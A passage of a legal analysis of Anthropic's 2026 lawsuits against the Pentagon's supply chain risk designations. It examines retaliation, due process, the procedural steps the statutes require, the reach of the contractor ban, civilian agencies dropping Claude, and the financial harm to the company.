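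Lin and Katsas were reviewing different acts, which explains more of their disagreement. Lin was judging the President's order and the contractor ban as well as a designation, and a refused contract term is a poor explanation for the order or the ban. Katsas was judging only the Section 4713 determination, which excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's own purchases and those of its contractors. Anthropic's brief listed Hegseth's post among the documents recording this determination, but the majority treated the post as an announcement of his intentions and the written determination of 3 March as the decision. It is quite possible that the government banned contractors from dealing with Anthropic out of anger at its speech, and that the Pentagon would have stopped buying Claude anyway.

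That does not fully reconcile the rulings, because Lin also held that the Section 3252 designation was retaliation. Hegseth made both determinations on the same day and explained them in nearly the same words. The two statutes define a supply chain risk differently, so he could have been right under only one of them, but he is unlikely to have had different motives for the two determinations.

A weakness of Lin's judgment is that she decided the case by summary judgment, although motive is often too uncertain for that. Two appeals judges have since looked at much the same events and found no retaliation. But both sides had agreed that the written record was complete enough for a final decision, and the Washington judges were not reviewing the contractor ban, which is the measure hardest to explain on contractual grounds.

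## Was Anthropic owed notice, and did the Pentagon follow the required steps?

Anthropic says Hegseth had to disclose his reasons and let the company respond before he acted, but he did neither. The company knew from his ultimatum that a designation might come, but it learned the factual basis only when the government produced its documents in court. Lin held that this violated the Constitution and that the Pentagon had also skipped steps Congress requires. The Washington majority held that the Pentagon could give its reasons and hear Anthropic's reply after the designation.

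### When the government owes a company a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law," and it protects companies as well as people. Due process usually requires the government to say what it plans to do and why, and to hear objections before it decides. But it applies only when the government takes something that counts as liberty or property, and nobody has a general right to win government contracts.

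A damaged reputation alone does not entitle someone to notice. Under what lawyers call the "stigma-plus" test, the government must also have taken away a legal right or benefit. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for a woman after a police chief put up notices in liquor shops naming her as an excessive drinker. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), Louisville police had sent shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man no court had convicted. The Court held that the harm to his reputation alone did not deprive him of liberty. The woman's case was different because the notices also barred the shops from selling her alcohol.

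In her August order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin found that Anthropic met both parts. Hegseth had officially labelled the company a danger to national security, and Trump had said it was putting American lives at risk. Anthropic had also lost the right it had shared with every other company to be considered for federal work.

The government replied that there was no real stigma, because news reports from April and June showed Anthropic's revenue growing. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had protected the company since March, and because an official finding that a firm threatens national security harms its reputation regardless of its sales. The government also said that some agencies had not yet obeyed the President when she issued the injunction. She answered that the scope of the orders mattered, not how quickly agencies carried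 them out.

Once a company has shown that it lost something the Constitution protects, a court has to decide how much process it was due, and when. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about stopping a man's disability benefits, tells judges to weigh three things:

- how much the private interest matters;
- how likely the government's procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far better safeguards would help;
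- the government's own interest, including the burden of extra procedure.

Eldridge lost under this test because the Court thought a full hearing could wait until after his payments stopped. But the agency had already told him its reasons and let him reply in writing, which is roughly what Anthropic says it should have had.

Lin thought both sides had important interests, so her decision depended mostly on the risk of a mistake. Michael had based his memo on a misunderstanding about whether Anthropic could access a deployed model. The company could have corrected him in a letter.

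The government usually justifies acting before giving notice by showing that a warning would defeat the purpose. A suspected terrorist group, for example, might empty its bank accounts if it knew a freeze was coming. Hegseth's actions weakened a similar argument the Pentagon could have made here, that a company planning sabotage might use the notice period to carry it out. He had given Anthropic three days' warning in his ultimatum, then ordered it to keep supplying the military for up to six months. The government also had no apparent secret to protect, since it later filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

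### The Hesai ruling

Nine days before Lin's decision, the D.C. Circuit ruled on a very similar complaint from Hesai, a Chinese company that makes lidar, the laser sensors some cars use to map their surroundings. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2024 without first warning it or hearing from it (Todd, 2026, *Litigators of the Week*). Hesai sued and lost in the district court, but the appeals court reversed in an opinion by Judge Garcia (2026).

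Lin relied heavily on this ruling. The appeals court had found that Hesai met the stigma-plus test because the listing hurt its reputation and automatically disqualified it from certain government contracts and financial help. Unless the Pentagon could show a particular need for haste, it had to tell Hesai its plans, disclose the unclassified evidence and allow at least a written reply. The D.C. Circuit had already applied this rule to groups that the State Department listed as foreign terrorist organisations. Lin saw no principled reason to treat a Section 3252 designation differently, and the government had not suggested one.

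Anthropic had made the same comparison in its April brief in Washington, before the Hesai ruling. The company argued that if the government must warn a suspected terrorist organisation before designating it, then it must surely warn an American software supplier.

On 14 August, however, the court rejected a due process claim by DJI, a Chinese drone maker on the same list, according to McNabb (2026) in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*. The D.C. Circuit (2026) recounts that the Secretary listed DJI without notice in October 2022, refused its petition for removal, and listed it again in January 2024. The listing DJI challenged came a year later. DJI may have lost partly because it had a longer history with the Pentagon and had already argued its case there, which weakened its complaint about surprise.

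Hesai's win was limited because the appeals court sent its designation back to the Pentagon without canceling it. Lin, by contrast, set aside Anthropic's Section 3252 designation because she found that it violated the law's substantive requirements as well as its procedural ones. The government had also shown no harm from the five months in which her injunction blocked the designation.

### Could the hearing come later?

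The government's main defence was that Anthropic had enough remedies after the fact. The Section 3252 letter gave the company thirty days to appeal to the Pentagon, and it could also sue. Lin held that such remedies are enough only when the government has a strong reason for acting first, and she found none. The President's order and the Hegseth post offered no appeal within the government, even afterward.

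The lawyers also pointed out that Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses about a designation. Lin agreed that the Pentagon can often use the statute lawfully without warning, because many targets will be foreign companies with no constitutional rights and sometimes there will be a real emergency. But Anthropic is an American company with a large federal business, and the government must follow the Constitution even when it complies with a statute.

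Lin already held this view in March, when she wrote that the lack of notice "likely violated" the company's due process rights (the forum LessWrong carries the text as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*).

### The steps Congress required

Both statutes make the Secretary complete certain steps before he excludes a supplier. The largest difference concerns the supplier itself.

| Step | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
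|---|---|---|
| Advice from officials | The Secretary consults procurement or other relevant officials. Pentagon regulations add a joint recommendation, based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence. | The chief acquisition officer and the chief information officer jointly recommend action against a "significant" risk. |
| Notice to the supplier | None required beforehand | The supplier learns of the recommendation and, where security allows, the reasons for it. It then has 30 days to respond. |
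| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. | The same two findings, after the Secretary has considered the supplier's response |
| Notice to Congress | Explains the risk, the milder measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not do | Gives the same explanation of milder measures and includes the joint recommendation |

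Section 4713 also lets the Secretary act first and notify the supplier and Congress later if "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise" of the power. He may do this only "to the extent necessary" and must complete the delayed steps as soon as practicable. Even then, he cannot skip the joint recommendation.

Section 3252 does not guarantee the supplier a hearing, so it relies on checks inside the government. If the Secretary neglects those checks, almost nothing prevents him from excluding a company on suspicion alone.

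### What the Pentagon left out

Lin found three failures under Section 3252, the most important of which concerned less intrusive measures. Hegseth wrote that none were reasonably available, but the record did not show which ones anyone had considered. Michael later swore that the department had considered them, again without naming any. Lin inferred that Hegseth had copied the statutory phrase without making the judgement it required.

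The six identical letters he sent to congressional committees did not discuss the alternatives either. This omission matters because an official who has to explain to Congress why cancelling a contract would not be enough must first consider cancelling it. Anthropic said it would have accepted a cancellation.

The last failure was that the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, rather than from the intelligence under secretary. Lin noted that Michael did not claim that the under secretary was unavailable or that anyone had amended the regulations. A department may well want its AI specialists to assess AI companies, but it has to follow its current rules until it amends them.

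### Would the missing steps have changed anything?

The government's main answer to these failures was "harmless error," the rule that a court should not overturn a decision because of a mistake that made no difference. Its lawyers argued that Hegseth would have made the same decision anyway, writing that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action." They also noted that Congress had not asked for more information after receiving his letters.

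Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, an error is harmless only if it "clearly had no bearing" on the procedure or the substance of the decision. Lin held that the government had not shown this. She reasoned that Hegseth was committed based on what he knew, and might have changed his mind if he had known more. She also could not infer from Congress's silence after an uninformative letter what it would have done after a more informative one. She quoted the Hesai ruling, in which the appeals court refused to presume that a chance to respond would have had no effect.

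When an agency skips required steps, the rule resolves any doubt about whether they would have mattered against the agency. Otherwise, the most stubborn officials would have the least reason to follow procedure. The government can therefore not rely on showing that Hegseth probably would have made the same decision. That prediction is quite plausible, since he had publicly accused Anthropic of betrayal and called his decision final, and a letter about model weights might not have changed his mind.

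The argument was also awkward for the rest of the government's case, because the more firmly Hegseth had made up his mind on Friday, the less likely the following week's paperwork was to record a real decision.

### A decision on Friday and reasons on Monday

Lin also reviewed that paperwork under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, which tests an agency's reasoning. She held that the Pentagon had failed this test, partly because its account of the danger contradicted the evidence and it had apparently ignored the milder measures. She also thought the official reasons were a pretext, partly because of the order of events.

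Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday evening, Michael finished his memo on Monday, and Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday. Apart from the vendor's preliminary report, every document supporting the designation dated from that Monday or Tuesday or was written for the lawsuit. Lin inferred that officials had assembled the reasons to justify a conclusion Hegseth had already ordered them to reach.

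The government replied that a Secretary may have a preference before the formal process begins. It cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court sided with the Biden administration over ending a policy that made some migrants wait in Mexico while American courts heard their cases. The administration had clearly wanted to end the policy before it wrote its final explanation. Lin thought the comparison weakened the Pentagon's argument. The agency in that case had spent six weeks on a question it had already studied. Michael produced his analysis one business day after Hegseth's post, and nobody had previously recorded Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

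She found a closer match in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Commerce Secretary had said he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights law, but the record showed that he had decided to add it before looking for a reason. The Supreme Court rejected that explanation as "contrived".

The memo's haste alone proves little, because a short memo written over a weekend can still be right, and Hegseth's staff had probably discussed the designation for several days after he threatened it on Tuesday 24 February. If Michael had finished the same memo on Thursday, the government could have defended its timing better, but the memo would still have contained the technical mistake and nothing about alternatives. The order of events helps explain those faults, since Michael had little reason to look for a milder option after his superior had publicly called the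 decision final.

Lin called it "a close call" whether Hegseth's instruction on Friday was the legal decision. If it was, every required step came too late. If the decision was Tuesday's determination, the steps came in roughly the right order but had little substance. She did not have to settle the question, because she found the designation unlawful either way.

### Urgency in the Washington case

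The Pentagon had a more obvious problem under Section 4713, which does require that the supplier get notice and 30 days to reply. Hegseth gave neither before he acted, so he needed the emergency exception. His entire explanation was one sentence stating that "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise of the authority," and he did not say what the emergency was.

Anthropic did not see even that sentence at first. The notice it received on 4 March gave no facts and did not mention an emergency. The government disclosed the determination, the joint recommendation and the Michael memo on 19 March, ten days after Anthropic had sued and hours before its own response to the stay request was due.

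In its April brief, Anthropic argued that the record ruled out an emergency. The Pentagon had known about the two usage limits for more than a year and had negotiated over them for months. Hegseth had also ordered the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months, so a 30-day wait could hardly be intolerable. Anthropic said that a general appeal to national security could not count as an emergency, because every Section 4713 designation must rest on national security and the emergency exception would then apply to all of them.

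The point about the six months is strong but not conclusive, because the Pentagon could have wanted to stop new purchases of Claude immediately while it removed existing copies more slowly. The most likely emergency is the active military conflict that the panel mentioned when it refused a stay in April. But Hegseth's sentence contains neither argument, and a court reviewing an agency is supposed to judge the reasons the agency gave.

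Anthropic also complained that Hegseth had ordered the designation in a post on 27 February, four days before he received the joint recommendation. The majority rejected this argument because it treated his written determination, not the post, as the decision. The determination and the recommendation are both dated 3 March.

Katsas and Rao rejected Anthropic's challenges under the statute, so the exclusion stood despite the lack of advance notice. In the D.C. Circuit's September opinion, Katsas wrote that the due process claim failed because the Pentagon "promptly notified the company of the exclusion and its supporting rationale" and then gave it "a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion."

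"Promptly" is a generous description, since the notice took a day but the reasons took sixteen. The timing suggests that Anthropic got the reasons because the government had a court deadline. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with Hesai, a decision of the same court, unless Hegseth's one-sentence finding counts as the particular need for haste that Hesai requires. The judges had very probably seen Hesai, because Anthropic sent them a new authority on 19 August, the day after that decision, and the government responded a week later.

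The difference may have a practical explanation. Hesai won the right to see the Pentagon's unclassified evidence and answer it. By September, Anthropic had already seen the Pentagon's reasons, answered them and received a decision, so sending the case back to repeat those steps might have achieved little.

### The request for reconsideration and the second petition

In that later round, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider. Under the emergency exception, the Secretary must promptly consider whatever the supplier submits and change his determination if appropriate. Anthropic had received the outcome by 4 June, but the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse does not include it. The Pentagon evidently refused, since the exclusion stayed in force and Anthropic kept fighting it.

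The second petition, No. 26-1162, almost certainly challenges that refusal, though this is inferred from the dates and not stated in the docket. The 60 days for challenging the March notice had ended in early May, and Anthropic filed the new petition within two weeks of reporting the Pentagon's decision. When the judges joined the two cases, they ordered another round of briefs, which ran until 3 August. Henderson would have denied the request for more briefing.

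The refusal probably helped the government on due process. In March it could only promise Anthropic a hearing, but by the time the judges ruled it could say that it had held one. It is less clear that the hearing was fair. Anthropic's April brief quoted the same court's 1978 observation that people tend to become "more close-minded and defensive" after making a final determination. Hegseth had already announced his publicly, and his department was reviewing its own accusation while defending it in two courts.

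Henderson concluded in her dissent that the Act does not cover what Anthropic did. On her reading, the exclusion would have been unlawful even if Hegseth had given the company the full 30 days and considered its entire reply.

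## How far the ban could reach: other agencies and contractors

Neither supply chain statute would have let Hegseth do everything that he and Trump announced on 27 February, even if he had followed every procedure. Both laws deal with what the Pentagon buys and the work contractors do for it. But the President's order covered every federal agency, and the contractor ban covered private business that didn't involve the government. The government's lawyers eventually stopped defending the contractor ban, but they defended the civilian agencies, arguing that each had simply made a choice about its software.

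### One firm under three measures

Suppose a company sells tents to the Army and uses Claude in its accounts department to match invoices with deliveries.

| Use of Claude | Section 3252 designation | President's order | Contractor ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tent maker's accounts department checks invoices | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden while the company sells to the military |
| The company also sells the Army a command system with Claude inside | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
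| The company also sells the Forest Service a stock-keeping tool built on Claude | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden while the company sells to the military |
| The National Endowment for the Arts designs its website | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

The designation does not cover a tent maker's accounts department, because its invoices are not part of a national security system. The government agreed with this reading. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Preliminary* (2026), an eyewitness account, reports that Lin asked at the March hearing about a firm that sold toilet paper to the military and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Justice Department lawyer Eric Hamilton replied that work unrelated to the Pentagon "is not the Department's concern."

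The President's order is directed at agencies, so it does not stop the tent maker from using Claude either. It does cover offices with no connection to defence. Lin's example in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) is the arts agency's website. Some officials also applied the order to subcontractors, so the Forest Service sale would be at risk. In one message, State Department staff were told to "strip them out as a sub."

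Only the contractor ban would force the tent maker to choose between Claude and the Army. The ban would apply even though the accounts department handled no military data. The phrase "any commercial activity" covers selling to Anthropic as well as buying from it, so the company could not sell Anthropic a tent either. Microsoft, a Pentagon supplier that had agreed to invest in Anthropic, would have faced the same choice on a much larger scale.

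### A ban that no law authorised

Section 3252 lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of certain purchases, but it does not let him tell contractors whom they may deal with in the rest of their business. Neither Hegseth nor his lawyers ever named a law that does.

The law firm Venable, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), compared Hegseth's statement with Part B of Section 889, the "Huawei ban" that Congress enacted in 2018. Part B bars federal contractors from using certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. A rule this broad is therefore possible, but it took an act of Congress that defined the equipment it covered. Section 889 also restricts only what contractors use, so a contractor could still sell its own products to Huawei. On paper, Hegseth therefore treated Anthropic more harshly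 than Congress had treated a company it suspected of helping Chinese intelligence.

Hamilton conceded most of this on 24 March. The Washington Examiner's *Judge suggests Pentagon's 'supply-chain risk' label is 'punishing' Anthropic* reports that he told Lin Section 3252 "does not go as far" as Hegseth's statement, and that he knew of no authority for a general ban on contractors' unrelated use of a product. He also agreed that the contractor ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and that the Pentagon did not intend to drop contractors for unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Lin told him, "You're standing here saying, we said it, but we didn't really mean it." When she asked why Hegseth had written the statement, Hamilton said he didn't know.

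The government still refused to agree to an injunction against the ban, though by its own account the order would have done it no harm. Hamilton said the Pentagon was "continuing to assess the situation" and would "take action as needed." Government lawyers are often reluctant to consent to a court order against a cabinet member, so the refusal may have been only caution. But a contractor's lawyer would have noticed that the Pentagon had not ruled out taking action.

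Mongan, arguing for Anthropic, said that millions of people had read Hegseth's post and that those who did not follow court filings needed "authoritative clarity." Hamilton replied that nothing needed clarifying because he had already explained how the Pentagon understood the post.

By July the government maintained that there had been no secondary boycott, meaning a boycott of those who deal with the real target. But *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), by the same eyewitness, reports that Harlow, who had replaced Hamilton, accepted that stopping Bank of America from using Claude to write code unrelated to government contracts would be an act of regulation. In its last brief, the government conceded that the ban had no statutory basis. In August Lin noted that the Pentagon had still not rescinded it.

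### Why a social media post counted as a decision

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review an agency's action only once it is final. This keeps companies from suing over drafts and passing remarks. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences.

The contractor ban easily met the first condition. Hegseth, the head of the department, had issued it, made it effective immediately and called it final. His staff followed up the designation with a formal determination, but nobody prepared one for the contractor ban, so the post was the only decision on the ban.

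The second condition is harder. The government argued that Hegseth could not have meant his words literally because he had no power to issue such an order. This argument has some logic, since a contractor could have ignored an order with no legal force without breaking the law.

Lin's best answer, in the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, was that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the ban by quietly declining to give a disobedient firm its next contract. The firm might never learn why. She also cited *CropLife America v. EPA* (2003), which supports treating a post on X as binding. In that case, the D.C. Circuit reviewed a press release as a binding rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had used it to announce that it would no longer consider certain pesticide studies on human subjects.

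She also pointed out that the government's argument would defeat the purpose of judicial review. If an order were not final because the official had no power to issue it, the most clearly unlawful orders would be the hardest to challenge. An official could threaten a whole industry and then escape a lawsuit by admitting that the threat had no legal force.

Hamilton's assurances made the threat less serious, but he gave them 25 days after the post. By then, a major law firm had told its contractor clients to review their use of Anthropic's technology immediately and "prepare to deploy alternatives." The advice was sensible, because a client that misjudged what Hegseth meant could have lost its military business.

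### What the civilian agencies did

The President's order allowed six months for agencies like the Pentagon to phase Claude out, but many civilian agencies acted within days. On the evening of the post, the General Services Administration (GSA) removed Anthropic from USAi.gov, a free platform where agencies try out AI models, and from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of goods and services at pre-negotiated prices that accounted for more than $52.5 billion in sales in the 2025 financial year. GSA said it was acting "in support of President Trump's directive." It also ended an August 2025 deal under which, according to GSA (2025), an agency could get Claude for up to a year for $1.

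Other agencies followed:

- The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced on X that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request on 28 February to authorise a Claude model, writing that its use was "strictly prohibited."
- At the Energy Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work it funded that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where Claude had been available to nearly 10,000 staff, shut it down.
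- The Treasury had removed the models from its systems by the end of the first week.
- Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks to keep staff away from Anthropic's tools.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access "until further guidance is received."

NASA also cut off at least some access to Claude. A month earlier, its Jet Propulsion Laboratory had announced that Claude had helped plan a rover's drive on Mars, as Axios noted in *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Lin's account mentions no agency that did its own assessment of Claude before dropping it.

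### Punishment or a choice of software?

Anthropic challenged these decisions under 5 U.S.C. § 558, part of the Administrative Procedure Act, which bars an agency from imposing a sanction or issuing an order "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law." Lin had already found that the President's order was retaliation for speech and that Anthropic had received no due process. She therefore concluded that no law authorised an agency to carry out the order.

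The government answered that the agencies were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping, choosing amongst optional AI models." An office that switches word processors has not punished the maker of the old one. Claude was also largely optional for the agencies. They paid a nominal dollar for it, and the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had listed it as a pilot project. Harlow told Lin in July that many of the defendant agencies used Claude only through a pilot due to expire on 30 August or through other companies' products.

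Lin replied that context matters, and that agency after agency had said it was implementing the President's order. She added that with each decision Anthropic immediately lost a customer and the chance of future business there. Those losses prove little by themselves, because any supplier loses a customer when an agency switches software. The claim depends on why the agencies switched.

GSA's removal of Anthropic from its catalogue is the hardest agency action for the government to defend. The catalogue also serves other federal agencies and state and local governments, so the removal took a choice away from those buyers. In April, after Lin's injunction, GSA (2026) put Anthropic back, explaining that it had removed the company "in accordance with President Trump’s directive." Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) had left every agency free to take any lawful step it could have taken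 before the two posts. GSA could therefore have made a new decision to drop Claude for reasons of its own, such as cost or quality, but it gave no such reasons.

The housekeeping defence is more plausible for an agency that let an unused trial lapse, but it doesn't explain the Energy Department's stop-work orders or the State Department's instruction to cancel everything "[p]er POTUS."

Lin ruled for Anthropic against nine agencies: the Pentagon, Treasury, State, Energy, Homeland Security, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. She rejected the same claim against Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those five had taken steps to obey the President, but she found too little evidence that they had made final decisions.

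That distinction fits Veterans Affairs, which was expressly waiting for guidance, but it fits the Securities and Exchange Commission less well. SEC staff received instructions to remove Claude from the website and make sure nobody could use it, which sounds about as final as Homeland Security's firewall blocks. Lin did not explain the difference agency by agency.

In March she used the Arts Endowment as an example of how far the order could reach, but the agency turned out to have done nothing to carry out the order. It won on every claim, as did the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board and the Executive Office of the President.

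Losing the Section 558 claim against the other five made little difference to Anthropic, because it won its First Amendment and due process claims against all of them. Lin found the civilian agencies' orders unauthorised because they violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, so if an appeals court rejected both constitutional rulings, the Section 558 ruling against those agencies would probably be overturned too.

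### The claim Anthropic lost

Anthropic also argued that Trump had no power to give the order, whatever his motive. It relied on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The Court held that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Anthropic said neither gave Trump the power to issue this one.

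Lin had called this claim novel in March and left it undecided, but she rejected it in August. Anthropic had cited four procurement statutes but was not suing for a violation of any of them. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a claim that a president exceeded his authority under a statute is not automatically a claim that he violated the Constitution. Anthropic therefore had to show that Trump had clearly exceeded any constitutional power he might have to direct the agencies, and Lin found that its brief references to the statutes and to Congress's control of spending were not enough.

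The comparison with Truman was always difficult because Truman took control of private companies' property, whereas Trump told his own subordinates to stop using a product. A president who runs the executive branch must have some say over what it buys, though Congress can limit it. Lin held that Anthropic had not proved its case, but she did not decide how much say the president has. That leaves room for a better-argued claim based on a particular procurement law.

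The agencies still could not carry out the order after the defeat, because Lin blocked them on other grounds. Trump was not a defendant, and she rejected the government's objection that she was issuing a judgment against him. As in *Youngstown*, the court could act against the officials who had to carry out his order.

How a president issues a ban matters for future orders. If Trump had told every agency to stop buying Claude in a dry memorandum that gave notice and did not mention Anthropic's politics, the company would have had much less evidence of retaliation and a weaker complaint about process. His June memorandum on AI contracts comes closer to that model because it sets a general rule.

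Soon after the posts, Lawfare pointed out that Section 3252 does not extend to other agencies, but that the 2018 Act could support a government-wide ban if officials followed its procedures. Those procedures, which the trade associations described in their brief, would have given Anthropic notice before the ban took effect.

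## How much harm the designation did to Anthropic

Anthropic's executives swore in March that the government's measures could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. Their forecast was so large because it assumed the government would enforce all of the broad measures Trump and Hegseth had announced in February. Anthropic's losses up to then were much smaller. Its revenue and valuation have since risen several times over, and it is hard to tell how much the dispute slowed that growth.

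### What the executives swore to

Lin repeats the main forecasts in the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If Anthropic could do no business with federal agencies or defence contractors, its executives expected it to lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon. The other forecast is a loss of "multiple billions of dollars" from the company's total revenue for 2026.

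AllMind's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales, harm reputation*, a summary of a news report, gives several smaller sums. One is annual recurring revenue, which is what existing subscriptions would bring in over a year if customers kept them.

| Figure | What it measures | Forecast or actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50–100% | Revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients | Forecast |
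| Multiple billions of dollars | Anthropic's total revenue in 2026 | Forecast |
| Hundreds of millions of dollars | Revenue tied to Pentagon work | Forecast |
| More than $150 million | Annual recurring revenue under immediate threat | Forecast |
| About $180 million | Negotiations with financial institutions | Disrupted, but not necessarily lost |
| More than $100 million | Future business that Anthropic had expected | Lost, but not yet earned |
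| Over 100 customers | Businesses that asked about the government's measures | Actual enquiries, with no sum attached |
| Multi-million-dollar annual contract | A partner that replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Actual loss of work, of unknown size |

The FDA case is the clearest loss in Lin's account. Anthropic's partner switched to a competitor's model to serve the agency, though Lin does not say whether the partner also stopped using Claude elsewhere. The FDA is a civilian agency, so the President's order probably caused the switch, rather than either Pentagon designation.

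The executives said that customers expressed "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about dealing with Anthropic, and that investors raised similar concerns. These enquiries are good evidence of alarm, but alarmed customers may still renew their contracts. The behaviour of defence contractors is stronger evidence of harm. Many were looking for ways to stop relying on Claude before Lin's March injunction, and the government did not dispute this.

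Anthropic cited these figures when it asked for a quick decision. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, raised the possible loss of billions at a hearing the day after the company sued. The executives had an interest in making the danger sound serious. They were also predicting how customers would react to something that had never happened to an American company, so even an honest forecast could have been badly wrong. But the government offered no competing estimate.

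### The sums in proportion

The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most about $100 million a year. In early March, LightSource carried a report that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was nearing $20 billion, up from about $14 billion weeks earlier. On that basis, a year of the agreement was worth at most about half of one per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, and the $150 million in threatened subscriptions was worth less than one per cent.

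A loss of billions would have been much more serious, since two billion dollars would have been a tenth of the March run rate and five billion a quarter of it. Anthropic could not have lost that much from government contracts alone. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) puts those contracts at less than 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue, and civilian agencies had been paying a nominal dollar for Claude.

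Most of the danger therefore came from private customers that also sell to the government. Businesses provided over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in January, according to the report on LightSource. A March commentary in Fortune warned of a "ripple effect" through Amazon's cloud division, Google, Palantir and the consultancies Accenture and Deloitte. If the big cloud companies had taken Hegseth's post literally, many customers with no connection to the military would have had to find another way to buy Claude.

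Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Pentagon, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026). Google took a similar position. Later in March, the government's lawyers told Judge Lin that the contractor ban had no legal effect. The largest forecasts of harm assumed that contractors would drop Claude, which was now less likely, although a cautious contractor could still do so.

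Only Anthropic's losses beyond its $200 million agreement with the Pentagon should count as harm from the designation, for example when a bank hesitated to sign or a contractor dropped Claude from work unrelated to the military. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon could have ended the agreement by ordinary means, so the company might have lost that money anyway.

### Why the harm matters in court

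The amount of harm a designation does to a company doesn't determine whether it is lawful. Harm matters mainly when a judge decides whether to block the government's action, since an injunction or a stay usually requires irreparable injury.

In its stay order of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's financial losses as irreparable, following its own decision in *In re NTE Connecticut* (2022). Financial losses are normally repairable because the winner of a lawsuit can collect damages, but Anthropic could not recover its lost sales from the government even if it won.

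A permanent injunction also requires an irreparable injury, under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), but Lin needed the financial forecasts less because she held that losing a constitutional right is itself an irreparable injury. The forecasts strengthened her conclusion, but Anthropic would have met that requirement even if they were much too high.

The government replied that Anthropic was still speaking freely, that its valuation had risen and that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. The last claim seems to conflict with the Washington stay order, in which the judges wrote that the Pentagon "has canceled its contracts with Anthropic," though the two statements may refer to different contracts.

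Lin answered that Anthropic had done well because of her March injunction. The injunction had restored the situation that existed before the two posts, so the company's growth while it was in force did not show what would happen if she lifted it. The government had also refused to agree to an injunction, and Lin was not convinced that it would leave Anthropic alone without one.

The judge's reasoning is sound for the President's order and the contractor ban, which she had blocked. But it does not fully explain Anthropic's growth, because her injunction never covered the Section 4713 designation. That designation stayed in force throughout, so Anthropic grew quickly while the Pentagon was still excluding it under one of the two statutes.

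### "Relatively contained"

The Washington judges were considering a stay of only the Section 4713 designation. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some degree of irreparable harm" and had documented potentially significant losses, particularly if other agencies copied the Pentagon. Lin's injunction, issued thirteen days earlier, was stopping the other agencies from obeying the President's order, so the Washington judges were weighing a smaller risk to Anthropic than she had in March.

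The panel also viewed the constitutional injuries differently and treated Anthropic's harm as mostly financial. It said that a hearing before the designation would have been valuable to the company only as a way to keep profitable contracts, and that Anthropic had not shown that the designation had deterred its speech during the lawsuit.

The judges questioned how large that harm was, quoting Amodei's public assurance on 5 March that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. This was awkward for Anthropic, which told a court days later that billions were at stake. The statements could both be honest, since Amodei was describing what the designation legally required, while his executives were forecasting how much the wider measures and customers' fears might hurt the company. But the panel was reviewing only the designation, so Amodei's description was more relevant.

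The panel also cited evidence that Anthropic had profited from its refusal. In his leaked memo, Amodei told staff that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that Claude had reached second in an app store. The judges also quoted a suggestion in Digiday that the forgone $200 million might prove excellent marketing. This evidence is weaker because app users bring in much less money than the businesses that provide most of Anthropic's revenue.

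On the government's side, the judges put the military's need for reliable AI during an active conflict. They gave several reasons for thinking that a stay would interfere with it:

- Anthropic had ruled out uses that the Pentagon considered essential.
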